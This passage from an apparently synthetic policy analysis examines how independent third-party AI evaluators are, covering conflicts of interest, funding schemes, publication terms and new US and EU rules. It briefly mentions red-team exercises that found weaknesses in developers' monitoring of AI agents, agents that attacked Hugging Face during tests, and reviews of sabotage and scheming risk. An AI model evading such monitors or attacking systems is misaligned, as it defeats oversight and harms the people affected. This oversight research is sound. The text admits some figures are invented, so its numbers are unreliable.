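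These figures are invented, but the difference between mild and damaging criticism is real. None of the six projects is known to have stopped a developer from releasing a model. That could be because the models were safe enough, because the evaluators were too cautious to object, or because nobody had asked the evaluators to decide whether a model should be released.

Published criticism also includes only the objections that survived negotiation over the questions, evidence and wording, and readers can't tell how many were dropped. An evaluator can honestly answer every question it is allowed to, while the developer keeps the most damaging one out of the agreement.

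An evaluator can agree with a developer without having been influenced by it. METR may have accepted Anthropic's conclusion about sabotage because it was correct. To tell whether the developer influenced the evaluator, an outsider would need to know what the evaluator asked to examine, what the developer refused, and how the report changed between the first draft and the last.

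## Do AI evaluators' own rules meet the nuclear conditions?

An evaluator can answer some of these questions before a project begins by publishing rules on whose money it takes, who may work on a case and what it will disclose. METR and Apollo Research have their own policies. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations, published a common standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce founded and chairs the forum. OpenAI and a network of government institutes issued guidance on testing in 2026. All of this is voluntary. As NPR reported in September, evaluators have no uniform rules and face a lopsided balance of power with the companies they assess.

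### Payment and shareholdings

METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose any that remain in the report concerned. Apollo, unlike METR, expects payment from the party it works for, generally at the market rate, until the field finds a better way to fund evaluations. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out four rules to limit the danger:

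1. Apollo's pay never depends on the result.
2. It takes no other grants or investments from an organisation that it evaluates or expects to evaluate.
3. Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation stays out of its evaluation.
4. Apollo refuses work that would misrepresent its research.

Under the second rule, a developer can't reward a lenient report with a research grant, but it could still offer another contract. The published norms don't limit how much of Apollo's income can come from one developer. The third rule requires the person to leave the case, which is stronger than requiring disclosure, but it covers only financial interests. A researcher who had helped a developer train a model not to scheme could later assess that model, as long as they held no shares in the company.

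AEF-1 relies more on disclosure. Bak-Coleman, who criticises the standard, quotes its main provisions on independence. The developer must not exercise "organizational or financial control" over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest, including any shares that the developer's competitors hold in it.

Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 doesn't expressly forbid control by a competitor. He cites Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors, in which Anthropic invested in April 2025. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire, and AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology go beyond requiring disclosure. When they write guidelines, a panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug can join the discussion but can't vote on the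 affected recommendations.

In September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum proposed stricter terms in an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. Under these terms, frontier developers should not own or govern an embedded evaluator or have "other significant commercial business" with it, and no payment should depend on the findings. Accenture would probably not qualify as an embedded evaluator at Anthropic, because the two companies also run a joint business group.

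### Staff who move between evaluators and developers

AEF-1's checklist includes a question about whether anyone working on an evaluation also currently works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman points out that an evaluator could truthfully answer "no" while considering a job offer from the developer, or a week after leaving a job there. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by comparison, asks authors about interests from the previous four years.

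He gives two examples from METR. One person working on an assessment of Anthropic in late 2026 was discussing a job with the company, but the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. Another, who had recently left OpenAI, contributed to the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. The report's checklist did not mention his former job.

The criticism of the checklist is sound, but AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts arguably covers a job offer. For the first example, Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures, so METR appears to have told readers more than the checklist required. It is harder to decide whether someone negotiating a job with a company should be assessing it at all, because readers who know about the negotiations still can't tell whether they softened the assessment.

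France's nuclear authority keeps its commissioners off cases involving firms they worked for in the past three years. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and auditing. Evaluators would lose some expertise, because people who have worked for a developer know where to look for problems. An evaluator could still use much of that knowledge by letting them explain how the company works while others write the conclusions.

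### What evaluators may publish

Under the forum's letter, a developer could remove material only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety, and would have limited time to do so. Evaluators could speak directly to the developer's board. They would be protected from retaliatory lawsuits, and their funding would continue after an unflattering report.

Transluce's chief executive signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted weaker terms on access and publication for its pilot at OpenAI. It was open about these limits, and a weak pilot may lead to a better agreement. But if the organisation that leads the forum couldn't get the forum's minimum conditions, smaller evaluators negotiating alone are unlikely to get them.

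Evaluators also impose some limits themselves. Apollo's research could help someone misuse a model, so it starts every new project at its strictest level of secrecy, and staff have to justify any relaxation. By contrast, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* favours maximum transparency except for sensitive details, such as test questions about biological weapons, according to a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute.

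Keeping information secret can also conflict with disclosing interests. *How we protect confidential information* (METR, 2026) lists METR's funding and its relationships with AI companies among the matters that METR classifies by sensitivity. METR's promise to disclose unmitigated conflicts should take priority, but outsiders have to trust METR to recognise which relationships create such conflicts.

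### Guidance on testing

The two sets of guidance from 2026 are mostly about how to run a good test. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) covers how outsiders should assess a model's capabilities and safeguards, and how to tell whether the results are valid. Common methods make results easier to compare. However, OpenAI is one of the companies under assessment, and if evaluators all followed its guidance, they could miss the same dangers. The nuclear fire risk method carried a similar risk, but the regulator, the NRC, wrote it jointly with the power industry.

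The government guidance is the *Best Practice* document published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network, formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, is made up of nine countries and the European Union. The document is for outside evaluators running automated tests, in which software marks a model's answers. It has no section on conflicts of interest, payment or the right to publish. It also excludes tests of safeguards and of how likely a model is to misbehave, and leaves most of the problems specific to testing AI agents to other guidance. Much of METR's and Apollo's work is on these kinds of testing.

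Its technical advice is still useful for independence. Evaluators should read test questions themselves where possible, and keep questions or answers private so developers can't train models on them. If another AI model marks the answers, people should check a sample of its marks. Evaluators should also record every change they make to a test and how it affected the results. An evaluator who follows this advice is less likely to inherit an error from a test someone else built.

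### What *Frontier AI Auditing* asks of an auditor

Brundage and his colleagues give the fullest account of what an independent AI auditor should do. They want auditors to verify a developer's claims about safety and security and to compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. An audit should cover the whole company, including models that only its own staff use. It should examine the risks of deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or tampering, and wider social harms such as addiction.

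Auditors would need access to the model's internals and training, and to the company's use of computing, records of safety decisions and staff. Auditors should choose their own measures and change the scope of the audit if they find something unexpected. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse once those assumptions no longer held, for example after a major change to the model.

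To protect independence, auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships with developers. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to look for a lenient auditor. Several organisations could work together where no single one has all the expertise needed. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which mainly differ in how much an auditor has to take on trust:

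- At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. This was the best existing practice in January 2026, and they recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI.
- At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the company. They recommend this as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
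- At AAL-3, the auditor takes still less for granted. Nobody can yet do this, for both technical and organisational reasons.
- At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out deception by the company serious enough to change the conclusions. This isn't yet possible either.

METR's review of Anthropic's first sabotage report was closer to AAL-1, because METR had to assume that Anthropic gave many of its answers in good faith. METR has since obtained employee-like access at Anthropic, which seems closer to AAL-2. Even AAL-2 would not rule out deception by the company.

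Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce contributed to the proposal and could gain work if companies or governments adopted it, although not every contributor endorses all of it. But the proposal is much stricter than the evaluators' existing rules, so it isn't just a defence of what they already do.

### The nuclear conditions, one by one

The nuclear guidance on separation and advice yields six conditions for sharing research. Access to raw data and freedom to publish are two further tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) applies AEF-1 to twelve evaluation projects. It notes that contract terms are undisclosed, and it treats an undocumented practice as unreported, not absent. "No evidence" in this table has the same meaning.

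| Condition | Written rule | Observed practice |
|---|---|---|
| Separate analyses | No evidence of a rule against advising a developer and later assessing it | METR has done both |
| Separate people | Apollo excludes staff with a financial interest. No evidence of a rule against reviewing one's own work | No evidence that evaluators use different staff for advice and assessment |
| Separate or independently used tools | Government guidance on choosing and checking tests | Evaluators often write their own tests but run them on developers' computers |
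| Stable and sufficient money and staff | The forum's letter calls for funding that is safe from retaliation | METR has large donations, but evaluators still rely on developers for access and some computing |
| Advance disclosure | AEF-1 requires disclosure of conflicts. No evidence of a duty to notify a public authority beforehand | METR disclosed an evaluator's job talks with Anthropic in its published assessment |
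| Decision by a public authority alone | No evaluator can create this by its own rules | Developers normally decide whether to release a model |
| Access to raw data | The forum's letter calls for access like that of senior staff | METR comes close at Anthropic, while Transluce has much less at OpenAI |
| Freedom to publish | The forum's letter restricts what developers can remove | METR can publish without Anthropic's veto, but Transluce can't publish on OpenAI's internal-only models |

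The rules are strongest on payment and conflicts of interest, and weakest on separating the work of helping a developer from the work of judging it. METR has advised developers on their frontier safety policies, which set out how a company will manage severe risks. It also reviews risk reports that companies write under such policies. This makes METR well informed, but METR would find it awkward to conclude that an approach it had recommended was inadequate.

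METR's work on monitoring raises the same problem. According to METR's *Updates* page, one of its staff spent three weeks in March 2026 trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to watch its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. That October METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's risk report on misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings. If the report relied on monitoring that Anthropic had repaired after the March exercise, METR was partly judging repairs its own work had prompted.

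Finding the weaknesses was worthwhile, and METR may have had good reasons to use its most knowledgeable people twice. A nuclear TSO in METR's place would have to assign different people to the review or ask another organisation to do it. METR and Apollo could both adopt that rule without any developer's permission, but they would need more specialists to follow it.

As a related safeguard, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators who work inside a company. Rotation would reduce the chance that they grow too familiar with the people they assess, and newcomers would periodically examine assumptions that their predecessors had accepted. Like the separation of staff, rotation works only if the evaluating organisation employs enough people with the right skills.

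Advance disclosure is harder to apply to AI evaluators, because they often have no regulator to notify. An evaluator could publish a notice before it starts work for a developer, but the developer may want to keep even the existence of an unreleased model secret.

### When the developer controls the test equipment

A nuclear assessor can run accident calculations on its own computers and send a fuel sample to another laboratory, but an AI evaluator testing a closed model normally sends its questions to the developer's servers. The developer controls which version of the model responds, what hidden instructions it has, which safeguards are on and how fast it runs. It may also be able to record the questions.

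Even a careful evaluator could test the wrong system without anyone acting in bad faith. An engineer might connect the evaluator to last week's version by mistake, or leave on a safety filter that makes the model look less capable. As with the faulty furnace sensors, adding more evaluators who use the same connection would help less than giving one of them a way to verify which model they were testing.

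One check is to repeat the test after release, when the evaluator can use the model as an ordinary customer. The scores will differ a little by chance. If a model completes about half of *n* tasks before release and the evaluator tries *n* similar tasks afterwards, chance alone will usually explain a gap smaller than about:

1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ *n*)

This is 14 percentage points for 100 tasks and about 4 for 1,000. A larger gap would be a reason to ask the developer what had changed, but the explanation could be innocent, such as a late improvement or a new safeguard. The check also comes too late if the release itself is dangerous, and it can't be done on a model that the company never releases.

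Embedding evaluators in the company solves some of this, because they can look at records of which version ran and speak to the engineers. But they then also do their own work on the company's systems. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes security measures that include company-managed devices, limited sessions and logs of what evaluators do. These measures can detect theft, but they can also show the developer what an evaluator is investigating. The paper warns that too much control over evaluators' access, notes or records could undermine the assessment.

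A sensible division would let the developer keep sensitive data on its premises while the evaluator kept its notes and draft conclusions where the developer couldn't read them. The notes might still contain trade secrets, so the evaluator would need secure storage, and the two sides would have to agree beforehand who could inspect that storage after a suspected leak.

### When nobody has to act on the finding

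Bak-Coleman notes that the idea of embedded evaluators draws on the NRC's resident inspectors, who work at nuclear plants. The two have similar access, but resident inspectors are employees of the NRC, which can order a plant to fix a problem or shut down. METR's staff at Anthropic work for a non-profit that can only report what they find.

In most cases the developer therefore both receives the assessment and decides what to do about it. In its guidance, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes outside assessment as something its members use "where appropriate", which leaves the companies to judge when it is. The White House accord of September 2026 didn't change this, since no regulation enforces it.

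The European Union is the main exception, because the Commission has legal powers over developers. An evaluator that the Commission appoints is in a position much closer to a TSO's. An evaluator working under a private contract in the same country may not be, even if it runs the same tests on the same model.

Publication matters more for AI evaluators than for TSOs because AI evaluators have no decision-maker to report to. A nuclear regulator can still act on a TSO's report that it keeps confidential for a good reason, but if an AI developer keeps a report confidential, perhaps only the developer will ever know about the danger. Publication lets customers, insurers, journalists and legislators respond, though none of them has to. The Gujarat experiment suggests that accurate information may not change much unless a regulator is likely to act on it.

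Evaluators can partly make up for this by arranging in advance to send their findings to someone besides the company's managers. Brundage and colleagues propose sending full reports to boards and, in some cases, regulators, with redacted versions for the public. A board can overrule a chief executive who wants to release a model too early. But board members also have duties to the company, so reporting to them does not replace a decision by a public authority.

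### Testing without permission

Defenders of AI evaluation can reply that some of the nuclear conditions matter less in this field. An evaluator doesn't need a test reactor or a shielded laboratory, and a few people can find something important quickly. In October 2026 METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring after three weeks of testing. When an evaluation needs so few people and so little equipment, several organisations can examine the same company, and no single one has to be perfectly independent.

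Evaluators can also test a model without asking the developer if its weights have been published. They can run it on computers they own or rent, repeat the test as often as they can afford and publish what they like. The developer can't switch the version being tested, see the questions or withdraw the model from people who already have it. For these models, evaluators can have more independent tools than most nuclear assessors, who often share computer codes and experimental data with the industry.

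METR lists 22 risk assessments and related projects on its website and marks three as having had no company involvement. Those three, all from the first half of 2025, covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose Chinese developers publish weights. The other 19 were partnerships with developers. METR is free to test more models without permission, so it presumably thinks it learns enough from partnerships to justify the restrictions.

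An evaluator can buy access to a released model whose weights are secret, like any customer. It then avoids the developer's conditions on what it may publish, but it still has to use the developer's servers, and it usually can't read the full chain of thought or retrain the model. It may also worry about being sued or losing its account. Brundage and colleagues want legal protection for good-faith safety research that follows established practice.

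Evaluators still need money even when starting costs are low. The government network's guidance acknowledges that outside evaluators will often have limited resources and must balance thoroughness against cost. It leaves open whether a cheaper version of a test, using less computing, counts as good practice. People who can design good tests are also scarce, and AI companies want to hire them.

Permission matters most when evaluators need a developer's internal models and records to answer a question. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI's own tests, and a customer using a released model could not have investigated why they attacked. METR has argued since January 2025 that models can be dangerous before their public release. As developers use unreleased models for more of their own work, a growing share of the risk will come from internal use that evaluators can't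 examine without permission.

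## Who should choose and pay AI evaluators?

Evaluators need a developer's permission to examine its internal models, but they don't necessarily need its money. Someone else can pay them, and the payer doesn't have to be the one who chooses them. Evaluators already use some of the following arrangements, and reformers have proposed the others:

| Arrangement | Route of the money | Who selects the evaluator | Who can end the arrangement | After an unwelcome finding |
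|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | Developer to evaluator | Developer | Developer | The developer can hire someone else next time |
| Philanthropy | Donor to evaluator | The donor decides whom to support, and the developer decides whom to admit | Donor, or the developer by withdrawing access | The evaluator keeps its income but may lose access |
| Pooled industry fund | Several developers to a fund, then to evaluator | Fund | Fund | The developer can't dismiss the evaluator but may stop contributing |
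| Levy or public budget | Developers or taxpayers to the state, then to evaluator | Public body | Public body or legislature | The developer can't withhold the money but can lobby for cuts |
| Insurance | Developer to insurer as a premium, then to evaluator | Insurer | Insurer | The insurer can raise the premium or refuse cover |

### Direct payment and donations

When a developer pays its evaluator, the company that creates a risk bears the cost of examining it. This seems fair, and it gives evaluators an income that can grow with the industry. But the developer also decides whether to rehire the evaluator. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns that many evaluators are small enough to become dependent on one company's contracts.

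They give the example of Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud. Andersen was one of the world's largest accounting firms, so having many other clients evidently did not protect its judgement.

Refusing payment that depends on the result, as Apollo Research does, doesn't stop a developer from dropping an evaluator after a harsh report.

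An evaluator funded by donations is not paid by the developer it assesses, although its donors may have interests of their own. AVERI, a non-profit that Miles Brundage founded to promote AI auditing, does not carry out audits itself. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of operations. Its donors included foundations, non-executive employees of frontier developers and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes standards for auditors to check. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support the whole field. METR's recent fundraising shows that a well-known evaluator can raise money successfully from donors, but a new one may not.

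### The AI Assessment Fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For the spending levels they used, which range from $19 billion to $100 billion, this comes to roughly $10–50 million per company, about what a large American company pays for its financial audit. The contribution would rise with investment, so a company spending $200 billion would owe $100 million. But a developer that rents computing power could owe much less than one that builds data centres, even if their models were equally dangerous.

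The fund would separate contributors from the choice of evaluator in several ways:

- An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society.
- The fund would select and pay the evaluators.
- Evaluators would have to meet published criteria and use approved methods.
- An evaluator would have to stop working with the same company after a set period.
- Evaluators could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

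A developer could then not pick a lenient evaluator or refuse to pay a harsh one. It could still influence the criteria and the approved methods, because Koivula and Tlaie want industry to help write them. The proposal also relies on companies choosing to join, because a non-profit can't impose sanctions on a company that has not agreed to them unless a law gives it that power.

The Frontier Model Forum already has an AI Safety Fund, which combines money from companies and philanthropists to support safety research. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, initially ran it. Koivula and Tlaie see this as a precedent and suggest that the Forum could start the new fund by expanding the existing one.

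But the two funds would have different conflicts of interest. A company that contributes to research grants usually has little at stake in any single result, but when it pays for an assessment of its own model, a product launch may depend on the outcome. If the Forum chose the non-profit that ran the Assessment Fund, developers would be choosing the body that chose their evaluators.

### One developer or a pool of five

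Suppose an evaluator with a budget of $10 million a year gets $4 million from one developer and $6 million from donors with no stake in the results. AVERI's plan works out to about $460,000 per employee per year. At that rate, the developer's money would pay for eight or nine jobs.

Suppose instead that the $4 million comes from a fund to which five developers each contribute $800,000. Assume that a developer that dislikes the evaluator's work stops paying half the time, and that the fund passes any loss on to the evaluator.

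If the evaluator reports that a developer's model is dangerous, the evaluator's expected loss is $2 million (0.5 × $4 million) under the direct contract and $400,000 (0.5 × $800,000) if the developer is one member of the pool.

But the evaluator might adopt a harder test that would delay every developer's next model. All five members of the pool would then have a reason to object, and the expected loss would be 5 × 0.5 × $800,000, or $2 million again.

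| What the evaluator does | Expected loss, one developer pays | Expected loss, voluntary pool | Expected loss, compulsory pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that a paying developer's model is dangerous | $2 million | $0.4 million | None |
| Adopts a harder test for every developer | $2 million | $2 million | None |

If the five developers decide separately whether to keep paying, the pool still cuts the evaluator's chance of losing all $4 million at once to 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If they decide together, perhaps through their trade association, the chance is 50%, the same as with a single payer. The pool therefore removes most of one company's power to punish a bad report, but it doesn't protect the evaluator when developers share an interest in lenient testing.

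A compulsory pool would stop developers from threatening to withhold payment. They could still press the fund to choose another evaluator or an easier test, and they would have only one organisation to persuade. The fund could also exclude an evaluator from working with all five developers, whereas under direct contracts an evaluator dropped by one could still work for the other four.

A developer with good safeguards might welcome a hard test that its rivals would fail. Shared liability could strengthen this motive. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), companies that had to help pay for each other's catastrophes would have a reason to monitor one another and share safety technology. A more direct remedy is to give public representatives a say over the fund's board, as the Health Effects Institute does with the EPA.

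### Levies and public budgets

A compulsory levy like Finland's would bring in companies that refused to join a voluntary fund, and a public body could choose the evaluator.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) also makes an economic argument for compulsory or public funding. It starts from the fact that everyone benefits from a good test of AI, while the organisation that builds it bears the whole cost. Let *V* be a test's value to society, *C* its cost and α the share of the value that its producer can capture, between 0 and 1. Society gains *V* − *C*, but the producer gains only α*V* − *C*.

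A test that costs $2 million and is worth $5 million to society, for example, is worth building, but a producer that captures 30% of that value would receive $1.5 million and lose money. Esposito and Zhang expect the problem to get worse, because tests stop distinguishing between models as the models improve, and few experts can write questions hard enough for new ones. Their model explains why they favour lasting public or quasi-public investment with independent governance, but it doesn't measure the size of the shortfall.

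CAISI already uses public money to test unreleased American models, but only by agreement with their developers. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) reported that in May 2026 the US government announced such agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

Public money can also bias evaluators. A government that wants its companies to beat foreign rivals may not welcome a report that delays them. Governments can cut safety research for ordinary budgetary reasons too, as happened at France's nuclear authority, ASNR. A levy paid into a separate fund would be harder to divert than an annual grant, provided the law restricted how the government could spend it.

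### Licensed private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government would set safety outcomes and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators, and the government would hold the regulators to its standards.

According to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, supporters of this approach think legislators understand frontier AI less well than the companies building it, and that fixed rules soon go out of date. In their view, private regulators could stay closer to the technology, and competition would push them to improve their methods. Dean Ball, another supporter, has proposed a version that developers could choose to join. Those that joined would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, according to *Liability for misuse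 of models*.

Several legislatures have taken up the idea, usually calling the private bodies independent verification organisations. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, which would report to federal overseers. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme for up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies in court but would not fully protect them from liability. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the model.

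The Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) objects that developers would usually choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Competition could then work against safety, because a verifier might win business by being cheaper, quicker and less demanding.

Hadfield's answer depends on the government identifying lax verifiers and revoking their licences. Suppose that developers under a strict verifier have a 1% chance of a disaster each year, and those under a lax one have a 2% chance. After ten years, the strict verifier has a 90% chance of a clean record and the lax one 82%. A government that looked only at disasters could seldom tell them apart, so it would need to repeat some of the verifiers' tests itself, as the researchers did with pollution audits in Gujarat. To do that, it would need much of the expertise it had hoped to leave to the market.

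### Insurers that carry the risk

LawAI's alternative is to require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a developer's risk may have to pay for the damage, so it has a financial reason to examine the developer carefully. It could employ its own evaluators or hire outside ones. If the developer legally needed cover to operate, an insurer's refusal to provide it would have more force than a non-profit's critical report.

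Insurers might also pay for research that no single company would fund. LawAI compares this with fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, but the owner doesn't profit from their safety. A company that insures the whole street does profit, and one that insures several AI developers could similarly benefit from research that made all their models safer.

The developer would still choose its insurer, and insurers compete for customers. But unlike a licensed verifier, a lenient insurer puts its own capital at risk.

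This works only if insurers can check what they are insuring. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that they often can't tell which models a business uses or whether its claimed safeguards exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed good ways to verify such claims. CSIS focuses mainly on businesses that use AI. An insurer covering a frontier developer might get better information by making access a condition of cover, but it would then need the same scarce experts as everyone else.

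Insurers may not want the business either. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked the US authorities for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. If the law required cover that nobody would sell, it would in effect ban frontier development, unless the state provided the cover.

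Trout (2024) proposes that the state should choose and pay AI evaluators. Developers of the largest models would pay the government a risk-based fee for each training run, and the government would act as insurer. Independent experts would study the risks and carry out safety research. Under this arrangement, the government could choose the evaluators.

Developers could also sell the risk to investors. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, in which investors put money into a separate legal entity and the developer pays them regular interest. If a defined AI catastrophe occurs, the investors lose some or all of their money. Investors would need someone to estimate the chance of such a catastrophe, and if the developer commissioned the estimate, it would again be choosing its own evaluator.

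Even a willing, well-informed insurer would care too little about the worst disasters. Suppose a policy covers up to $1 billion, and a disaster costing $50 billion has a 1% chance each year. A safeguard that halves that chance saves society an expected $250 million a year but saves the insurer only $5 million. If the safeguard costs $20 million a year, the insurer has no financial reason to insist on it.

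The insurer also doesn't have to pay for harm unless the courts hold the developer liable. Koivula and Tlaie therefore want stronger liability laws alongside insurance. An insurer also has little reason to publish what its evaluators find. It can respond to a worrying report by raising the premium, without telling the public or a rival insurer why.

### What laws and agreements require

As of December 2026, the main laws and agreements leave most developers free to choose their own evaluators:

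| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Is outside assessment compulsory? | Who selects the evaluator or auditor | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In use, voluntary to sign | Signatories promise it in specified cases | Developer | Evaluators get free access |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, with audits from 2028 | Yes, every year | Developer | Developer may pay, but not according to the result |
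| California SB 813 | Signed, with procedures due by 2028 | No | Whoever commissions the work | Market rates, but not according to the result |
| California AB 1405 | Signed, with registration compulsory from 2029 | No | Whoever commissions the audit | Reasonable pay allowed |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | Signatories promise it | Developer | No rule |

#### The EU code of practice

The code is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Koivula and Tlaie note that the code specifies when an independent assessment is required. Kahn reported that it also requires developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access for testing. This saves evaluators a large expense but doesn't pay their staff. Separately, the Commission can appoint experts, which is the main way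 an EU evaluator can work without being chosen by the developer.

#### Illinois SB 315

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 2028, frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) notes that neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires this.

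The developer selects and pays the auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) explains that neither may have a financial interest in the other apart from the fee, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. It is unclear whether Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic would count as a prohibited financial interest.

Auditors must have access to the unredacted material they reasonably need, but developers can impose security measures. The engrossed bill, an earlier text of the law published as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, allows these to include limits on note-taking and a requirement to read documents on the company's premises. Its section on audits has no rule against replacing an auditor after a critical report.

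The audit covers whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and how good its internal controls are. It does not assess the safety of a particular model, so a developer could pass while following a weak safety framework of its own. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send it to the state. A developer that fails to get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, which is small for a company of this size.

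Cooley warns companies that audits may expose weaknesses to regulators and supply evidence for lawsuits. An audit report could therefore cost a company more than the fine. These disclosures make audits useful to the public, but they also give a developer a reason to look for an auditor who words criticism gently.

#### California SB 813 and AB 1405

California's governor signed both bills on 9 September 2026. An earlier version of SB 813 offered developers protection from lawsuits if they met the standards of a licensed private body. Legislators passed a weaker version, although LawAI described the bill as having failed. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to develop a system for designating verifiers by 1 January 2028. It doesn't require any developer to hire one, and Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the scheme voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's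 Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. An audit that follows the identified standards can be evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it.

When deciding whether to designate a verifier, the agency must consider whether the verifier manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the assessed company's control. Verifiers must report relevant changes in their funding every year. The law allows them to take market-rate payment from the companies they assess, an arrangement LawAI objects to.

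AB 1405 has stricter rules on people and earlier work. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out covered audits, which examine the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) includes these rules:

- An auditor may not evaluate a system or control that it materially helped to design or operate for the company.
- Nobody may negotiate for a job with the company while working on its audit.
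- Someone who had a responsible role in the subject of the audit at the company must wait 12 months before auditing it.
- The report must describe any important gaps in the evidence or access.

The first rule could stop Apollo from auditing OpenAI's use of the anti-scheming training method that the two developed together. The second rule would have removed the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic, if that assessment had been a covered audit. But much of what METR and Apollo do under private agreements may fall outside the law. Accountants and accounting firms can follow their own professional standards instead of these independence rules.

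Legislators also weakened the job rule before passing the bill. An earlier version barred auditors from accepting a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version applies only during the audit, so an auditor could write a favourable report and apply to the company as soon as the audit ends.

#### The White House accord

The voluntary September accord covers outside evaluation, internal controls and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. An independent board committee is to receive the evaluators' reports. The accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

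The accord's clause on outside evaluators, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), calls for independence but sets no rules on shareholdings, fees or dismissal. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "police yourselves". The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps" later, but until then developers can decide what "independent" means.

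#### A levy that could pay for audits

Levi and colleagues report that Illinois can charge large frontier developers fees, divided pro rata, to cover the cost of administering its act. These fees don't currently pay for audits. If legislators let the state appoint auditors and pay them from these fees, developers would still bear the cost but could no longer choose or dismiss their auditors.
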